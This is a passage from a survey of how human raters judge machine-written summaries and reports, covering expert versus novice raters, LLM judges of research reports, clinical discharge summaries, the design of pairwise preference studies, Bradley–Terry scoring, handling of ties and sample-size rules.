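Part of this mismatch is a disagreement among lawyers. ROUGE compared each program's summary with the headnote, a summary published with the judgment. Before the ratings began, the two graduates and a professor told Shukla and colleagues that they were not very satisfied with the headnotes, because a good summary should represent every part of the judgment. The graduates then applied this standard, which they had helped to set, using a form that listed the parts and so reminded them what to look for. Since no novices filled in the same form, the study cannot show how much of what the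 experts noticed depended on legal training.

Shukla and colleagues also report very low correlations between the experts' overall scores and the metrics, from 0.07 to 0.21. These figures are less informative than they look because each is an average of seven correlations, one per program, and each of those was calculated from only five court judgments. A correlation over five points is very unstable. These correlations also compare the same program's summaries of different cases, while a developer usually wants to know which program is better.

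### Specialists on research reports

Specialists in other fields have compared whole answers instead of scoring their parts. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to choose between two long answers and explain their choices. None of the automatic metrics they tested predicted the experts' preferences. Xu, Song and colleagues advised researchers to stop relying on a single overall score and to judge qualities such as factuality and completeness separately.

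Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied this problem with "deep research" systems, which search for papers and write a long report with citations in answer to a question. They wanted to know how far human preferences can validate an automatic judge of such reports. Their judge was part of ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions from real users. It uses a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score four qualities:

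- coverage: the share of the necessary points that the report includes, according to an automatically generated list
- relevance: the share of paragraphs that directly address the question
- citation precision: the share of citations that at least partly support their claims
- citation recall: the share of claims that the citations fully support

The overall score is the average of the four.

Five specialists rated the reports, four of them computer scientists and the fifth a mathematician who had worked on computer science texts before. For each of 200 questions, two specialists read the same three reports, which came from three of six systems, and each awarded gold, silver and bronze medals according to personal preference, with ties allowed. Each set of medals gives three pairwise preferences, so there were 600 pairs. Rating a set of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. At the average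 wage of $31 an hour, the ratings must have cost around $10,000, compared with the $55 that Gillick and Liu spent on crowd workers.

The two specialists gave the same answer on 55.0% of pairs. The other 45.0% include pairs where one saw a tie and the other chose a winner. Hwang and colleagues say that giving half credit for those pairs raises agreement to 82.9%, but half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, even if every disagreement were of this kind. The 82.9% would make sense if they gave full credit. In that case, the specialists preferred opposite reports in about 17% of pairs, and only one of them saw a tie in another 28%.

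After Hwang and colleagues set a threshold for treating close scores as ties, the automatic judge's overall score matched the specialists' preferences on 51.6% of pairs, nearly as often as the specialists matched each other. But when both specialists gave the same answer, the judge disagreed with them more than a third of the time.

The judge and the specialists agreed more closely on the ranking of systems, with a Kendall's tau of 0.40 compared with 0.25 for individual verdicts. Much of the remaining disagreement came from one system, Elicit, which the judge ranked second and the specialists fifth. Without Elicit, the tau for the ranking rose to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports into the same format to hide which system wrote them, and they suspect that this may have made Elicit's reports less appealing, which may partly explain the specialists' lower ranking.

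Agreement also depended on which systems were compared. On pairs from the best and worst of the six systems, the specialists agreed with each other 73.1% of the time and the judge matched them 83.7% of the time. On pairs from the two best systems, the specialists agreed 55.3% of the time and the judge matched them 43.4% of the time. As with the German forum summaries, agreement looks better when the summaries range widely in quality.

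Overall preferences were a poor check on the judge's scores for single qualities. In a smaller part of the study, specialists also rated each quality, and the judge's coverage score matched their overall preference on only 25.0% of pairs but their own coverage ratings on 58.3%. A specialist who cares most about citations may prefer a report that covers less, and the specialists did differ in what they cared about. One specialist's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using overall preferences only to compare systems, and asking about each quality directly when testing a score for it.

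### Experts judging their own questions

Hwang and colleagues also varied how well the specialists knew the topic. In their near-expert condition, the four computer scientists each chose five benchmark questions in or near their own field. In the deep-expert condition, each of the five specialists wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. They then judged reports that answered those questions.

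The table shows how often the automatic judge's verdict matched the specialists', with Kendall's tau in brackets. The first row uses the specialists' overall preferences, and the other rows use their ratings of the separate qualities.

| Specialists' judgement | Near-experts (60 pairs) | Deep experts (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% (0.50) | 57.3% (0.25) |
| Average of the four qualities | 66.7% (0.42) | 58.7% (0.33) |
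| Coverage | 58.3% (0.49) | 60.0% (0.21) |
| Relevance | 43.3% (0.26) | 54.7% (0.23) |
| Citation precision | 50.0% (0.32) | 50.7% (0.27) |
| Citation recall | 63.3% (0.59) | 53.3% (0.43) |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that depth of expertise has a significant effect and that the judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. The numbers are too small to support this. On overall preference, the judge matched near-experts on 39 of 60 pairs and deep experts on 43 of 75, a gap of 7.7 percentage points. The standard error of that gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance from one sample to another, is

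√(0.650 × 0.350 / 60 + 0.573 × 0.427 / 75) ≈ 0.084

or 8.4 points. A gap smaller than its own standard error could easily be due to chance. The formula also assumes that the 135 pairs are independent. In fact they come in threes from 45 questions, and five people judged them all, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The conditions differed in more than expertise. The questions were different, and the mathematician took part only in the second condition. A system called Falcon replaced Elicit, which was no longer available to the researchers. One might expect that change to raise agreement, since leaving Elicit out of the main study had raised it from 51.6% to 58.9%. The deep experts had also written the questions themselves, so they knew what answers they were hoping for, which is different from knowing the field.

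Hwang and colleagues see the strongest effect of expertise in relevance, but the results there are puzzling. Deep experts agreed with the judge more often than near-experts did, by 11.4 points, yet the rank correlation was slightly lower. The 11.4-point gap too could be due to chance.

A follow-up gives somewhat better evidence that expertise matters. Hwang and colleagues revisited 151 cases where a specialist and the judge had disagreed about relevance, and showed the specialist the judge's reasoning when it was available. Specialists in both conditions insisted on their original answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion (p = 0.004). The test again treats cases from the same few people as independent. But the result is plausible, since someone who knows a topic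 well has less reason to defer to a machine's explanation.

None of this shows which group was right, because the study measures agreement with an automatic judge. A deep expert who catches an error that the judge missed will lower the agreement, and so will one with eccentric taste. To distinguish these cases, researchers could ask two people with the same deep expertise to judge the same reports separately. If the two agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge would probably be wrong. This part of the study doesn't allow that comparison, because each question had only one rater.

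In a separate check by Hwang and colleagues, 15 researchers in AI and language technology read 80 claims from the reports, along with the cited evidence. They agreed with the judge 69% of the time about whether the evidence fully supported the claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted support that the researchers found incomplete. Their knowledge may have helped them see what was missing, but they were also instructed to accept a claim only if the sources supported every aspect of it. Novices with the same instructions might have been just as strict.

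### Novices and experts as readers

Experts and novices may prefer different summaries without either group being wrong. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, has readers of both kinds. For *Automated Summarization of Stack Overflow Posts*, Kou, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked 12 graduate students to compare summaries of 40 answers from the site. Each student saw ten answers, with three summaries of each. For each answer, they chose the most helpful, most comprehensive and most concise summary, the one that gave the best overview, and the one they would like to see in practice.

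Before reading each answer, the students rated their knowledge of its topic from 1 ("Haven't even heard of it before") to 7 ("I am an expert"). Kou and colleagues counted ratings of 1 or 2 as novice and 6 or 7 as expert, so the same student could be an expert on one question and a novice on another.

Novices tended to prefer the summaries from one of the researchers' two programs, which the students as a whole more often chose as concise and helpful. Experts tended to prefer the other program's summaries, which the students more often chose as comprehensive. The difference between levels of expertise was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). Kou and colleagues suggest that long summaries overwhelm novices, while experts want the extra information and can handle it.

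The researchers did not test this explanation, for example by giving both groups a short and a long version of the same summary. Their significance test also assumes independent choices, but the same 12 people made all the choices, with each person making five for every answer they read. A few students with strong tastes and a lot of confidence could therefore have produced much of the pattern. Even the three students who read the same answer all picked the same one of the researchers' two programs in only 40% of cases.

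Still, the finding is a problem for treating experts as the reference standard, because a developer who tested the two programs only on experts would have been more likely to choose the one that novices liked less. Hwang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about research reports. They recommend deep experts for judging detailed content, but say that near-experts may be the more reliable raters when an automatic judge is supposed to stand in for a general user.

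### Physicians on clinical summaries

Medicine has produced the largest recent comparisons by domain experts, usually of a language model's summaries with a clinician's. In an influential early example, *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2024), ten physicians compared summaries of radiology reports, patients' questions and progress notes without knowing who or what had written them. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, a later study of guidance on knee injuries, describes the result as a frequent preference for GPT-4's summaries. More precisely, the physicians judged the best model's summary better than the expert's in 36% of comparisons and equally good in 45%.

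Most of these source texts were short. A discharge summary, by contrast, has to cover a whole hospital stay, including diagnoses, treatment and next steps, using information scattered across many notes. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* warns that Van Veen and colleagues' result may not carry over to this task, and the first studies of discharge summaries were less favourable to the models.

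In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior hospital physicians reviewed summaries of 100 stays at the University of California, San Francisco. They liked the physicians' and the model's summaries about equally, although the model's contained more errors. A developer who had collected only preferences would have missed the difference in errors.

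Clinicians can also give two sets of summaries equal overall scores but trust one set more. In the Dutch study *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing which came from the model. They scored the model's summaries lower for completeness and higher for conciseness, with no significant difference in correctness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the model and the physicians, but both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. In a total score, conciseness can offset a missing detail, but a clinician deciding whether to rely on a summary may still distrust it because of the omission.

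Two studies from late 2026 favour the models much more clearly. The larger is *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, November 2026). According to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, it covered 1,294 hospital stays, half with a summary by GPT-4o mini and half with the clinician's original. Twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries assessed them without knowing which was which. They would have approved 92% of the model's summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'.

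The doctors also scored the potential harm from missing or incorrect information. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that they gave a score of 3 or higher to 26.2% of the model's summaries and 45.1% of the clinicians'. For the follow-up care section, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. Recognising such omissions takes medical knowledge, and the doctors had the full patient record to check against.

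The second study, from Stony Brook University, used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and concentrated on longer stays. *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026) reports that physicians compared the two summaries of each of 60 cases and preferred the model's 95% of the time. They found the model's summaries easier to understand, explain to patients and use in follow-up care. They also counted fewer clinically relevant omissions in them, but saw no significant difference in potential harm.

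The Stony Brook physicians compared two summaries of the same case, so differences between patients could not affect the result, but a preference alone does not show whether either summary was good enough to use. The London doctors saw only one summary per stay, which makes the comparison between model and clinician less direct. However, their answers show that about 30% of the clinicians' summaries needed more than minor changes.

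The London study also compared the model's summaries with documents that busy doctors had written during ordinary work, not with the best that a doctor could do. This gave the model an advantage, as did its instructions, which the team had designed with clinicians. In a pilot with 52 hospital stays, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, the team had developed templates for the clinical summary and the follow-up plan. If those templates contain what hospital doctors like to see, that would help explain why other hospital doctors approved of the summaries. Their approval reflects a real merit, but other qualities may matter more to the people who receive the summaries.

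The London raters were domain experts with experience writing discharge summaries, not the family doctors and patients who mainly receive them. Imperial College London says the team still has to check whether family doctors find the summaries useful and easy to work with. A family doctor might care more about which drugs to stop than about the course of the hospital stay. The Stony Brook physicians predicted how easy the summaries would be to explain to patients, but patients could be asked directly.

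### Professional science writers

Some raters know both the subject and how to summarise it. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes the journal *Science*, employs writers who summarise new papers for journalists. From December 2023 to December 2024 it had ChatGPT summarise 64 of these papers, and reported the results in 2025. The writers who had already summarised the papers rated ChatGPT's summaries.

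ChatGPT's summaries averaged 2.26 out of 5 on whether they could blend in with the team's own. The writers found that ChatGPT could imitate the structure of their summaries but tended to sacrifice accuracy for simplicity. Its work needed so much checking that it would not have saved them time.

These raters were unusually well qualified to find mistakes because they had studied each paper closely enough to write about it. They were also comparing ChatGPT with their own work, in a house style they had mastered, and judging a tool that might replace them. A low rating for blending in could mean that a summary was inaccurate or merely that it was written differently. The models are now more than two years old, so the ratings are weak evidence about current systems. To separate accuracy from style and self-interest, the AAAS could have mixed ChatGPT's summaries with those of other human writers,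 hidden their origin and asked the journalists who use the summaries to rate them too.

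## How pairwise preference questions work

To set up a pairwise question, researchers decide which texts to put side by side, what else the rater sees, how to word the question and which answers to allow. They can also hide who or what wrote each text, as the AAAS could have done.

### From texts to recorded answers

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and writes an answer that cites them, in effect summarizing several sources. The study used six responses of about 250 words for each of 65 search topics. Paid writers wrote three of them, as a bulleted list, an essay and a news article, and a 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote the other three in the same formats.

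A set of n texts forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For their CrowdRAG-25 collection, Gienapp and colleagues used six responses to each of 65 topics, which gives 15 pairs per topic and 975 overall. They showed 377 of these pairs a second time in reverse order, for a total of 1,352. Five crowd workers answered seven questions about each pair, which makes 47,320 judgements.

The number of pairs grows quickly as systems are added. SummEval's 16 systems would form 120 pairs for every article. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) recommends judging every pair if the budget allows, but most researchers have to choose a sample. The sample must connect all the systems, because if raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, their judgments don't show how A compares with C.

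Raters may also favour whichever text comes first, so researchers usually randomise the order or show each pair both ways. Gienapp and colleagues used their reversed pairs to look for this bias, reasoning that it should make two workers who saw the same order agree more often than two who saw opposite orders. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.18 and 0.20 for the two orders separately and 0.18 for both together, so they concluded that order did not matter. This check would miss a moderate bias. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the first one wins 55% of the votes. Two workers who saw the same order would agree 50.5% of the time, and two who saw opposite orders 49.5%. Counting how often workers chose the first response would have been a more sensitive test.

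What raters can judge depends on whether they see the source. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness because workers would have had to compare each response closely with its sources. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, avoided questions about content and overall quality for the same reason. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, had professional proofreaders rank three summaries of a news article on one page and showed them the article only on the next page. One of their questions was which summary best captured the main details of the event, but a rater who has not read the article can judge only how detailed a summary seems.

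The wording of the question can reverse the result. GPT-4's summaries beat those of StableLM, an open model, in 79% of comparisons when Shaib and colleagues asked only for an order of preference, but StableLM won most of the time when they asked about the main details. In a smaller reversal, StableLM beat another open model, FlanT5, in 54% of comparisons on the plain question but only 47% when the proofreaders imagined they were monitoring world news. With 100 articles, this seven-point shift could easily be chance.

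Readers of a study need the wording of each question as well as the name of the quality it measures. In CrowdRAG-25, "topical correctness" refers to which response "better answers the query", not to whether its statements are true.

Researchers must also decide whether to allow ties. Gienapp and colleagues allowed a neutral answer on six of their questions but not on overall quality. A forced choice gets a decision from every rater, but the decision is arbitrary when the texts are nearly the same. A tie option avoids this, although raters differ widely in how often they use it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, one expert never declared a tie and another declared one in 25.7% of comparisons. A tie is also ambiguous, because the rater may think that both texts are good or that neither is. Offering "both good" and "neither" as separate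 answers would remove this ambiguity.

Agreement figures also depend on whether raters can call a tie. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Their kappa of about 0.43 implies a chance agreement of about 50%, so they must nearly always have chosen one report over the other. Hwang and colleagues' specialists agreed on only 55% of pairs of similar reports, but they could also call a tie, which gave them a third possible answer and more ways to disagree.

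Researchers can have raters rank several texts instead of asking about each pair. A ranking of k texts implies k(k − 1)/2 preferences, so each of the proofreaders' three-way rankings gave Shaib and colleagues three. Best-worst scaling takes even less work because raters pick only the best and the worst text in a set. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) point out in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* that with four texts, these two answers determine the preference in five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

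Preferences taken from the same ranking are not independent. A rater who ranks A above B and B above C cannot also say that C is better than A. Researchers should therefore record which preferences came from the same ranking, along with the rater, the order of presentation and the exact question. If they keep only the majority's choice, nobody can later check whether raters favoured the first text or whether one rater always preferred the same system.

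### Turning preferences into scores

The simplest summary of the answers is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins. Win rates can mislead when systems face different opponents, since a system that meets only weak ones will look strong. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It gives each system i a score s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

Each system's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each system a 50% chance, and a system that leads by about 0.69 should win twice as often as it loses.

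Suppose raters compare systems A, B and C, with 30 judgements for each pair:

- A beats B 22 to 8
- B beats C 22 to 8
- A beats C 22 to 8

A has 44 wins in total, B has 30 and C has 16. To find the scores, it is easier to work with strengths, p_i = exp(s_i). The usual method starts with equal strengths and updates them repeatedly. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) describes the rule:

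new p_i = (wins of i) / (sum over opponents j of n_ij / (p_i + p_j))

Here n_ij is the number of times raters compared i with j. In the first round, all strengths are 1, so A's new strength is 44 / (30/2 + 30/2) = 1.47. The table shows the strengths after each round, rescaled to add up to 3.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
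| Final | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The final strengths are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. If we set C's score to 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.39. With these scores, the model predicts that A beats B in 20 of 30 comparisons, B beats C in 20 and A beats C in 24. The totals match the data exactly (A still has 44 wins), but the results for individual pairs do not. Raters preferred A to C no more often than they preferred A to B. The model cannot reproduce this because, in the model, A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C.

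*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: a single number describes each text's quality, preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), and answers do not depend on who gives them. It adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions.

### Cycles and ties

The model fails most clearly when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B 20 to 10, B beats C 20 to 10, and C beats A 20 to 10. Each system has 30 wins, so the first update gives 30 / (30/2 + 30/2) = 1 for all three, and the strengths never change. The model predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair has a clear winner. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that raters could not tell the systems apart. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that avoids this problem by giving each text several numbers instead of one.

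A cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. Ten raters might rank the systems A, B, C, another ten B, C, A, and another ten C, A, B. Together, these rankings produce exactly the results above. The first group might want the most detailed summary, the second the clearest and the third the shortest. An aspect question would reveal these differences, which an overall question combines into apparent indifference.

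Individuals also contradict themselves, though perhaps not often. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026), researchers compared academic publication venues two at a time, and only 3.3% of their choices went against the ranking that best fitted their own answers. Choosing between familiar journals is probably easier than between unfamiliar summaries, and Gillick and Liu warned about broken transitivity in pairwise comparisons of summaries.

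Ties create a different problem, because the result depends on how the researcher counts them. If 10 raters prefer A, none prefer B and 20 call a tie, counting each tie as half a win for both gives A a lead of 20 to 10, the same as if 20 raters had preferred A and 10 had preferred B. If the researcher drops the ties, A leads 10 to 0, and the Bradley–Terry model has no finite estimate of A's lead. Public leaderboards that update scores after every comparison move the two systems' scores closer together after a tie, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains, so the higher-rated system loses points.

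Another option is to model a tie as a third answer. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses Davidson's model, which gives the three outcomes the weights exp(s_i), exp(s_j) and ν·exp((s_i + s_j)/2), where ν reflects how readily raters declare ties. If ν is 1 and the systems are equally strong, a third of the answers should be ties. If one system is 16 times as strong, the weights are 16, 1 and 4, and the share of ties falls to 4/21, or 19%. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) notes that ties are most likely between equals, which makes sense for chess players. For summaries, this assumption fails when raters declare ties because they cannot judge the question.

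A ranking can remain reliable with a moderate number of ties. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) added artificial ties to comparisons of five models, and the ranking kept a correlation of 0.8 with the reference ranking until ties made up half the outcomes. But these ties were added at random, whereas real ties tend to occur in the pairs that are hardest to tell apart.

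### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Researchers often choose pairwise questions because they expect raters to agree more. These questions remove disagreements about how to use a rating scale, and these can be large. The aesthetics experts' individual averages, for example, ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. But agreement also depends on the quality being judged and on how different the texts are.

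Steen and Markert made the best-controlled comparison of scoring and ranking. They took 100 news articles, each with a reference summary and summaries by four systems, and recruited a separate group of 60 crowd workers for each task. Some workers scored the summaries from 1 to 7, while others ranked all five summaries of an article without ties. Steen and Markert ran one scoring study and one ranking study for coherence, and another of each for repetition.

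Mieskes, Loza Mencía and Kronsbein (2020), in *A Data Set for the Analysis of Text Quality Dimensions*, also collected both scores and pairwise preferences. First, 26 trained annotators gave scores from 1 to 5 to summaries of web documents on 49 educational topics. Then 64 crowd workers compared pairs of summaries in 43,218 forced choices, with seven workers answering each question about each pair. CrowdRAG-25 also includes a small study in which workers rated 47 responses on four-point scales. The table shows alpha for some of the qualities in the three studies.

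| Study and quality | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Steen and Markert: coherence | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Steen and Markert: repetition | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Mieskes and colleagues: overall quality | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Mieskes and colleagues: information content | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Mieskes and colleagues: non-redundancy | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Gienapp and colleagues: overall quality | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Gienapp and colleagues: broad coverage | 0.23 | 0.44 |

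Ranking worked better for coherence, where the summaries differed a good deal. It worked worse for repetition. Most ratings there were a 7, meaning no repetition, so the workers who ranked had to invent an order, and several complained about this. Even so, both formats put the systems in compatible orders. When Steen and Markert split each study into two halves with different workers and articles, the system averages from the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.91.

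Ratings seem more reliable than pairwise comparisons in all of Mieskes and colleagues' results, but trained annotators gave the ratings and crowd workers made the comparisons. The two groups also judged partly different sets of systems. Because of these differences, the results cannot show which format is more reliable.

The crowd could hardly judge some qualities. Mieskes and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of the seven votes that went to the more popular summary. They considered the results well above chance, which they put at 4/7, or 57%. But 4/7 is the smallest majority that seven votes can produce. If all seven workers tossed coins, the majority would average 65.6%. The observed figures were barely higher, at 66.4% for non-redundancy and 67.0% for referential clarity (whether it is clear what words like "it" refer to). Agreement on overall quality was higher, at 74.3%.

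In CrowdRAG-25, comparisons reached about twice the agreement of ratings on every quality. Both columns exclude the workers that a statistical model estimated to be least competent, who were about a quarter of all workers in the pairwise study. Excluding them raised the average alpha for comparisons from 0.19 to 0.41. Agreement was bound to rise, because the model estimates competence largely from how well a worker's answers fit everyone else's. But with the same exclusion, ratings reached only 0.21, so the advantage of comparisons is probably real, although the set of ratings was much smaller.

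The advantage disappeared when the responses were close. On about a fifth of the pairs, the five workers reached no majority on most of the seven questions. Gienapp and colleagues chose these pairs because the workers disagreed, so their low agreement is expected. But when three of the researchers judged 30 of the pairs, their alpha also averaged only 0.03. More skilled raters did not help, because the responses differed too little.

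Pairwise judgements did not save money either. They cost about 8 cents each, including pilot studies, compared with about 12 cents per rating. But six responses form 15 pairs and need only six ratings, so covering one topic with five workers and seven questions would cost about $41 with pairs and $26 with ratings. Steen and Markert measured working time instead, and found that ranking took less time than rating to produce a reliable order of the systems for coherence, but more time for repetition.

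Steen and Markert suggest using ratings when many summaries are similar in the quality being judged. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) compared ratings with best-worst scaling, and its results do not fit this advice well. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles often differ little in consistency, as SummEval's high scores showed, yet best-worst scaling had a split-half reliability of 0.88 for them, against 0.46 for ratings. For summaries of BBC articles from the XSum collection, the two formats were about equally reliable, at 0.90 and 0.93. Best-worst scaling may work better than a full ranking for similar summaries because raters need not order the ones in the middle.

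*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that raters agreed more when they saw two translations side by side. But when they only ranked the translations, without marking errors, they declared more ties and were worse at detecting subtle differences.

Ratings and pairwise choices can also give different results for the same texts. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for answers by Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. They converted the ratings into preferences, counting equal scores as ties, and found that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of 500 comparisons. In 45% of all comparisons, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and only 14% had opposite winners. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. Repeating one of the formats with new raters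 would also have produced some disagreement.

### How many judgements a comparison needs

With a fixed budget, a researcher can collect several judgements of each summary, or collect only one and cover more articles. Steen and Markert show that collecting several is wasteful for comparing systems, though most of the studies they surveyed did so.

A formula makes the reason clear. Let D be how much the true gap between two systems varies from article to article, and E the random error in one judgement of that gap. With m articles and N judgements in total, the variance of the estimated average gap is

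D/m + E/N

Suppose D is 1, E is 2 and the budget is 300 judgements. Three judgements for each of 100 articles give a variance of 0.0167, and one judgement for each of 300 articles gives 0.0100. Matching that lower variance with three judgements per article would take 500 judgements. Repeating judgements on the same article reduces only the second term, while adding articles reduces both.

Steen and Markert confirmed this with their own data. Samples in which each worker judged different articles matched the full results at least as well as samples of the same size with several workers per article, and usually better. Their advice is compatible with Iskender and colleagues' recommendation of ten or more workers per summary. Many judgements per summary help show whether one particular summary is good, for example to test an automatic metric at the instance level, but they are a poor way to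 find out which system is better on average. A study with a single judgement per summary cannot measure agreement, however, so researchers would still want a small overlap.

Having too few raters can also make equally good systems appear different. Steen and Markert simulated ratings of equally good systems, with three people judging the summaries of all 100 articles. Common statistical tests found a significant difference in about 40% of trials, instead of the expected 5%. The tests treat every judgement as independent, but each rater leans towards certain systems, and three people's leanings do not cancel out. With 60 raters, the error rate was only about three percentage points too high. The median study in Mei and colleagues' survey, with three raters and 170 items, is close to the worst case they simulated. Statistical models that account for each rater's leanings avoid these false positives,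 but they cannot make up for having so few raters.

Shaib and colleagues tested how many articles a comparison needs. They used human rankings of summaries by GPT-4, FlanT5 and StableLM for 100 articles from each of three news collections. From each set of 100, they drew 1,000 random samples of 25 articles and 1,000 of 50, and checked whether the same system won. They report that the winner occasionally changed with 25 articles but never with 50, and conclude that 50 articles are enough to show which of two models people prefer.

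That is hard to believe for the closest pair, in which StableLM beat FlanT5 in 54% of comparisons. If each article counts as one win or loss, about one in six samples of 50 drawn from those 100 articles should have favoured FlanT5. More importantly, the test treats the result from 100 articles as the truth. A win rate of 54% on 100 articles has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it doesn't show which of the two models readers would prefer in general.

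How large a sample must be depends on how far apart the systems are. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) explains that the true difference, the variability of human judgements and the budget together determine whether a study can detect a winner. For pairwise choices, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives an approximate rule. To have a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

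n ≈ 2.63 / (p − 0.5)²

judgements, where p is the true win rate. The table applies the rule to several win rates.

| True win rate | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 29 |
| 70% | 66 |
| 66% | 103 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52% | 6,575 |

Fewer than 100 judgements are therefore enough only if raters prefer one system about two-thirds of the time or more. GPT-4's 79% against StableLM is well above that. A true win rate of 54% would require more than 1,600 judgements. Lee's rule gives a minimum because it leaves out ties and assumes independent judgements. Three proofreaders' opinions of 100 articles, for example, are not 300 independent judgements.

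Small differences between systems are common and take many judgements to detect. Lee examined 34 pairs of models that each had at least 200 judgements, excluding ties, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers. In six of the pairs, the win rate was within ten points of 50%, and it would typically have taken about 500 judgements to detect the difference. A developer who tests a small improvement on 50 articles will therefore probably miss it. Lee warns researchers not to treat a failure to find a difference as proof that two systems are equal.

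### Better, but good enough?

Pairwise preferences do not show whether either text is good, however large the sample. Only the differences between scores matter in the Bradley–Terry model, so five excellent systems can receive the same scores as five terrible ones.

In CrowdRAG-25, GPT-4o's responses received an average grade of 4.2 for overall quality, and the paid writers' responses received 2.8. Gienapp and colleagues calculated these grades by ranking the six responses on each topic, rather than marking each response out of six, so the grades always average 3.5. They show that GPT-4o did better than the writers, but not whether either set of responses was good. The workers also did not check whether the statements were true.

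In Steen and Markert's study of repetition, ratings showed that most summaries had no noticeable repetition. Workers who ranked the summaries still produced an order from best to worst, which on its own might suggest that the lowest-ranked system had a problem. A high win rate also does not prove that a difference is important. If two summaries are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly everyone will prefer the correct one.

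Researchers can find out more by including a text of known quality, such as a summary its intended readers already use, or by asking a second question. For example, raters could say whether they would approve the summary they preferred, as the London doctors did for discharge summaries.

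## What raters reward when asked which summary is better

A preference does not show why the rater chose that summary. Suppose summary A is short and correct, while summary B covers two more points but gets a date wrong. A rater who cares most about coverage picks B, and one who cares most about accuracy picks A. A third rater doesn't notice the wrong date and picks B without weighing accuracy. Asking only which summary is better combines these judgements into one answer. Hwang and colleagues found that even specialists weigh the qualities differently when they judge research reports.

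### Estimating the weight of each factor

In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) looked for the reasons behind human preferences in data that OpenAI released in 2020. They used 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with a human choice for each pair, and formed 1,254 pairs of news summaries from overall quality scores.

GPT-4 checked each summary for clarity, fluency, invented facts and facts unrelated to the main point. It also checked whether the summary matched the source's style and purpose. For example, the summary of a request for advice should also be a request for advice. Hu and colleagues measured length, overlap with the source and vocabulary automatically. Each summary received a list of factors, such as "in the longest quarter" or "two invented facts".

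They then applied the Bradley–Terry model to factors instead of systems. When a rater preferred a summary, each of its factors scored a win over each of the other summary's factors, leaving out any that the two shared. In one example from the paper, a rater compares a summary with eight factors to one with seven, so a single choice produces 56 wins. If the rater chose the longer summary, "in the longest quarter" would score a win over "two invented facts", even if the rater had noticed neither.

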